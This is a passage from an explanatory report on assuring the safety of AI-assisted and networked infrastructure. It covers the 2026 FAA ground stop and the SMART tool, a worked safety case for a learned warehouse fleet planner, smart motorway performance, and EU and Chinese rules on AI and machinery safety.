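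According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026), radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres, on both primary and backup lines. Yet only 69 new routers were running, less than 2% of the more than 3,600 that the FAA expects to convert. Updating a few parts first limits the harm only if those parts can't overload something that all the others use. Ten updated robots could stop the whole warehouse by flooding its wireless network, unless the network limits how many messages each robot can send.

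L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. It said it had tested the equipment for years and completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disruption. Regression tests can find such a fault only if the test network contains the same mix of old and new equipment. After the ground stop, the FAA carried out a partial rollback by disabling a suspect function on about 60 routers.

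### Did an AI tool contribute?

Three days before the ground stop, the FAA extended an AI tool called SMART to all 22 centres. SMART combines data on weather, flight paths and staffing to forecast congestion. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* explains that specialists send its recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers for consideration. The timing led people to ask whether SMART had contributed to the ground stop.

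Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied this on the day of the ground stop. *FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight Ground Stop* (Blake, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called a direct link "impossible" because SMART has no connection to the core radar and tracking systems. That argument would be strong if network records confirmed the lack of a connection. But both the company and the department had an interest in clearing the tool, and SMART has to get its flight data from somewhere. Investigators would need to check whether any of that data crossed the overloaded network.

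Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was more cautious. Carr reports in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* that Mullin said there was no initial indication of a link but that officials were looking into the possibility. His statement was not evidence against the tool.

In October, before the ground stop, House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the rollout and explain how it had tested SMART, according to FedScoop's *FAA blames telecommunications issue for nationwide ground stop*. They also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the tool. These requests are not evidence that SMART caused a failure in November.

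Bedford's account explains the ground stop without implicating SMART, but it is preliminary. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that on 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. That inquiry concerns the contractor, not the AI tool. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* adds that he requested an audit of the FAA's oversight. Duffy called the failure "our vendor's error" and said the router was sound, although L3Harris had asked the router's manufacturer to modify its software.

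AI might also have contributed indirectly to the wider series of US outages that month, which affected cash machines, Outlook and iCloud. eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) attributes almost all of them to routine maintenance or software bugs. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI tools now find security weaknesses so quickly that companies and agencies are under pressure to repair many at once. This explanation is plausible, but the article doesn't trace any outage to such a repair. It fits the ground stop poorly because the router was part of a long-planned replacement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no proof that the outages were connected and no sign of a cyberattack.

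On the published evidence, the router installation is by far the best explanation for the ground stop. To rule out a contribution from SMART, investigators would need records of which systems sent messages that day, but Duffy and L3Harris disagree about access even to the network logs. Duffy told senators that the company hadn't handed them over, while L3Harris said FAA officials had begun reviewing them on 14 November.

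The warehouse can avoid such a dispute if its four companies agree beforehand to keep logs they can all read. Each entry should include the sender, the software version and a time from a synchronised clock. The operator should also avoid introducing a new planner and new network equipment in the same week.

### Keeping intruders off the links

Someone who can send false messages could deliberately cause any of the failures in the tests. In 2014, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that a working traffic signal network had weak protection against outsiders. Even with a conflict monitor, an intruder could cause long delays.

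VDA 5050 leaves security to the companies that set up the network. Each robot and computer in the warehouse should have to authenticate, or prove its identity, usually with a digital certificate, before it can send a message. The software should also limit what each sender may do, so that a robot can report its own position but can't give orders to others.

Separate networks limit the damage if authentication fails. Office computers and visitors' phones don't need access to the robots' network. The remote staff should connect through a single controlled entry point and lose access when the job is finished. The robots' safety scanners and brakes should work without the network, because an intruder who takes over the cloud planner can send false orders with a valid certificate.

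Security measures can stop the fleet. If the certificates for the cloud planner and the on-site computer expire on the same night, the robots will reject orders from both. The engineers should give the two certificates different expiry dates and include an expired certificate in the failure tests.

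## Safety cases, standards and legal duties

An operator that has run simulations, trials and failure tests still has to explain why the results show that the risk is acceptable. Many operators do this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

### A safety case for a learned planner

Suppose 200 warehouse robots share some aisles with staff, and the operator wants to replace its rule-based fleet planner with a learned one. The claim is that the new planner doesn't raise the risk of robots striking people.

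To make this testable, the operator has to choose a unit and a margin. It counts strikes per hour that people spend at work rather than strikes per order, because a planner that filled 20% more orders could cause 20% more strikes without changing the rate per order. It also allows a rise of up to 10%, since no trial can prove that a rate hasn't risen at all.

The safety case holds only for the tested version of the planner, at speeds up to 2 m/s, on a dry floor, with a working safety-rated scanner on every robot.

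The rate of strikes equals the number of times robots meet people multiplied by the chance that a robot fails to stop. The planner could make either worse, so the argument needs three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The planner can't override a robot's scanner or brakes | Circuit diagrams, and tests in which the planner orders a robot forward while a test object is in its way |
| Robots meet people no more than 10% more often | Logs of emergency stops caused by people, under both planners |
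| Robots have as much room to stop as before | The speed and the remaining gap at each of those stops |

Suppose people caused 400 emergency stops in 60 days under the old planner and 380 in 60 days under the new one, with the same hours worked. The count fell by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a 17% fall to a 9% rise. This is just enough to support the second sub-claim. If the operator had tested each planner for only 30 days and found the same rates, the interval would have extended to a 16% rise.

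The best objection is that the logs record only what the scanners detect. They miss anyone who leans into a robot's lane above the scanner's beam, and that is the person the robot is most likely to hit. The learned planner might send more robots past the workstations, where people lean over, so strikes could rise while logged stops fell. To answer this, the operator could have someone watch ceiling-camera footage from randomly chosen hours under each planner and count the close passes that the scanners missed. Until then, the evidence supports only a claim about people the scanners can detect.

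### What AMLAS adds

This case says almost nothing about how the planner learned. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers that part. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine reusable patterns of argument with a process that has six stages:

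1. Engineers state what the learned component does and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. They turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. They justify the training data.
4. They justify the choice of model and the way they trained it.
5. They test the model on data its developers haven't used.
6. They check that it still meets its requirements inside the complete system.

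The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking.

AMLAS suits a pedestrian detector better than a fleet planner. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers. A planner trained by reinforcement learning produces its own examples by acting in a simulator. In the third stage of AMLAS, the engineers would therefore have to justify the simulator and the reward as well as any recorded data. They would also need requirements for how 200 robots behave together, which they can't get from the accuracy of single decisions.

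### The risk of confirmation bias

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York says its method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, generates "a compelling and detailed safety case". Critics of safety cases worry about this aim. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook other evidence.

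The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

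This bias also affects checklists, since an engineer working through one is under the same pressure to finish it. A written argument at least gives outsiders specific steps to attack, but someone has to be given that job. The warehouse operator could pay an independent team to write the case against the planner, and agree before the trial which results would refute the claim. If it had chosen the 10% margin after seeing that a 9% rise was possible, the margin would not test the claim.

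### Smart motorways after the trial

England's smart motorways had a hazard analysis and a successful trial. The trial began on the M42 in 2006. It opened the hard shoulder to traffic only at busy times and had refuges about every 500 m. On later "all lane running" motorways, the hard shoulder became a permanent traffic lane and refuges could be up to 2.5 km apart.

Suppose a failing car can roll another 500 m. On the trial layout it would always reach a refuge, but with refuges 2.5 km apart it would do so only one time in five. Otherwise, the driver's safety depends on how quickly someone notices the car and closes the lane. The trial's result was sound for its own layout, but it does not show that the wider spacing is safe.

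The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) reports that the government published an action plan in March 2020. In April 2023 it cancelled new smart motorways, citing the cost and drivers' lack of confidence, but kept the existing ones open. National Highways, the state-owned company that runs them, finished building 151 more emergency areas in March 2025.

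Radar now detects stopped vehicles on these roads. In tests at 25 sites in 2025, it detected 85% of them, against a target of 80%, and took 16.2 seconds on average to raise an alert. In a lane carrying 1,500 cars an hour, about seven more cars would arrive in that time. Some sites perform worse than the national average detection rate, and one stretch of the M1 has missed the 80% target three years in a row.

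Detecting a stopped vehicle helps only if the signs can then warn drivers. In January 2026 the cameras, traffic detectors, signs and signals were available 95% of the time. National Highways should have met a target of 97% by March 2025. If the signs work 95% of the time and fail independently of the radar, the radar will detect the vehicle and the signs will work in about 81% of cases. A power cut that disables both would lower that figure.

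Whether these roads are safe enough is still disputed. National Highways told Highways Magazine, in *AA analysis suggests smart motorways missing targets*, that smart motorways overall "remain our safest roads". *AA analysis of smart motorway reports 2026* (2026), a motoring organisation's reading of 16 official evaluations, found safety worse on some schemes and mixed on most. Both could be right, because smart motorways can be safe on average even if some schemes are not. The Office of Rail and Road expects no firm conclusions about the action plan before 2028, eight years after the plan began, and doubts that even those will be definitive.

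### Standards for one machine and for many

Most safety standards cover a machine and the place where it works. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, covers braking, speed, detection of people and floor preparation, including room for a person to step out of a truck's way. It doesn't require a planner to choose good routes or avoid deadlock. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers robot arms in one part and the workplaces built around them in another. A robot that only carries shelves therefore falls under ISO 3691-4, while one with an arm on top may have to meet both standards.

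Neither standard explains how to show that a neural network is safe. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) pointed out that European machinery standards didn't consider machine learning for safety functions. Conventional standards assign each function a safety integrity level and use it to select measures against faults. The paper proposes that engineers use an assurance case (a broader term than "safety case") to argue that their chosen measures are sufficient.

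The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly. A fleet planner belongs in the indirect group if it changes how often the scanners have to stop a robot. But the report is guidance, so nobody can certify a planner against it. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements.

Far fewer safety standards and legal duties apply to whole fleets than to individual machines. VDA 5050 standardises fleet messages but excludes safety. European machinery law can treat several machines as one if a common control system makes them work as a whole, and whoever assembles them then takes on the manufacturer's duties. This rule could cover a warehouse fleet, but not a city where separate companies run the signals, robotaxis and navigation apps.

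### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The regulation's introduction adds that software meant solely to optimise performance or improve efficiency has no safety function, and that the supplier determines the purpose.

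Variable speed limits like those on I-24 would probably qualify, because they are meant to slow drivers before they reach a queue. A supplier of signal software meant to reduce delay could argue that its product doesn't qualify. The second half of the definition might still cover the software, since a malfunction could hold up an ambulance, but the text is unclear on whether such an indirect danger is enough.

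High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The Omnibus postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New safety components in road traffic, and other listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate |
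| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older systems are otherwise exempt until their design changes significantly. The AI Act equates such a change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance. This test is hard to apply to retraining an old signal controller that never had an assessment.

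A separate law, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This could include a scanner that has learned to recognise people, but not a planner with no safety function. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it is sold.

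The Omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct application to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised AI standards exist under the regulation yet, although its essential safety requirements still apply.

### China's standard for automated driving

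China issued its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires simulation, field and road tests. It applies to Level 3 systems, which may require a driver to take over, and Level 4 systems, which must operate without one in their intended conditions. IGARR's *China* (2026), which predates the final text, lists safety case assessment among the standard's methods.

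The June draft required a car to control itself safely with its own systems when communications became unstable or remote help failed, according to 凤凰网科技. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text but doesn't give the wording, so the only evidence for this requirement is the draft. The requirement would be directly relevant to the Wuhan stoppage if the cars there lost contact with their cloud platform, but it applies to each car separately, not to a whole fleet.

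Shanghai's rules deal more directly with fleets. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, summarises measures in force since 30 October. Its compiler used language models and warns that it isn't authoritative. A company testing driverless cars must send staff to a stranded car within 15 minutes. It normally needs one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval, so a fleet of 800 would need at least 267 officers. The guide also lists rules on immediate suspension and reporting after serious incidents.

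### Monitoring after release

A safety case describes the system at the time of its release, so the operator has to keep checking that its conditions still hold. The warehouse planner caused 380 emergency stops in 60 days, or about 44 a week. The operator could investigate any week with more than 60 stops. If the underlying rate stayed the same, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every two years. If the rate doubled, the first week would almost certainly trigger one, but a 20% rise would take about six weeks on average to do so. The operator should therefore also check monthly totals, along with brake tests and the camera samples.

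Someone on duty must have the authority to switch back to the old planner before the cause of a poor result is known. Otherwise the result can lead to little except more measurement. On English motorways, a site can fall short of the detection target for years because the target applies to the national average. National Highways has set up a working group to review individual sites.

Under the AI Act, the operator of a high-risk system must monitor it. If the system may present a serious risk, the operator must suspend its use and inform the supplier. The supplier must collect data on performance, correct any fault and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the monitoring rules as in force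 since 2 August 2026, but they may have little effect before December 2027 because the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then.

### Dividing responsibility

The law doesn't assign every decision, so contracts and permits have to fill the gaps. One workable division would be:

| Problem | Who acts first | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stops rise under a new planner | The warehouse operator restores the old planner | The supplier finds the cause and warns other customers |
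| A robot's scanner misses a test object | The operator takes the robot out of service | The manufacturer checks robots of the same type |
| Learned signals delay ambulances | The city switches to a tested fixed plan | The supplier corrects the software, and the city retests it with the ambulance service |
| Many robotaxis stop at once | The robotaxi company moves them and limits its service | The city manages traffic and reviews the permit |

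A city usually operates its own signals, but it can also take on a supplier's duties. Under the AI Act, an operator becomes a "provider", the Act's term for the party with the main legal duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a new high-risk purpose. A city could become a provider if it bought software to reduce delay and then used it to protect pedestrians.

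Responsibility for an accident depends heavily on who holds the records. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that lets courts order manufacturers and operators to hand over complete driving data. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let a court presume a defect if a company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose. Cities can ask for more in their permits, such as access to a robotaxi company's logs within a day of a mass stoppage. They have less leverage over a navigation service that operates without a permit, even when its directions have filled a street with traffic.
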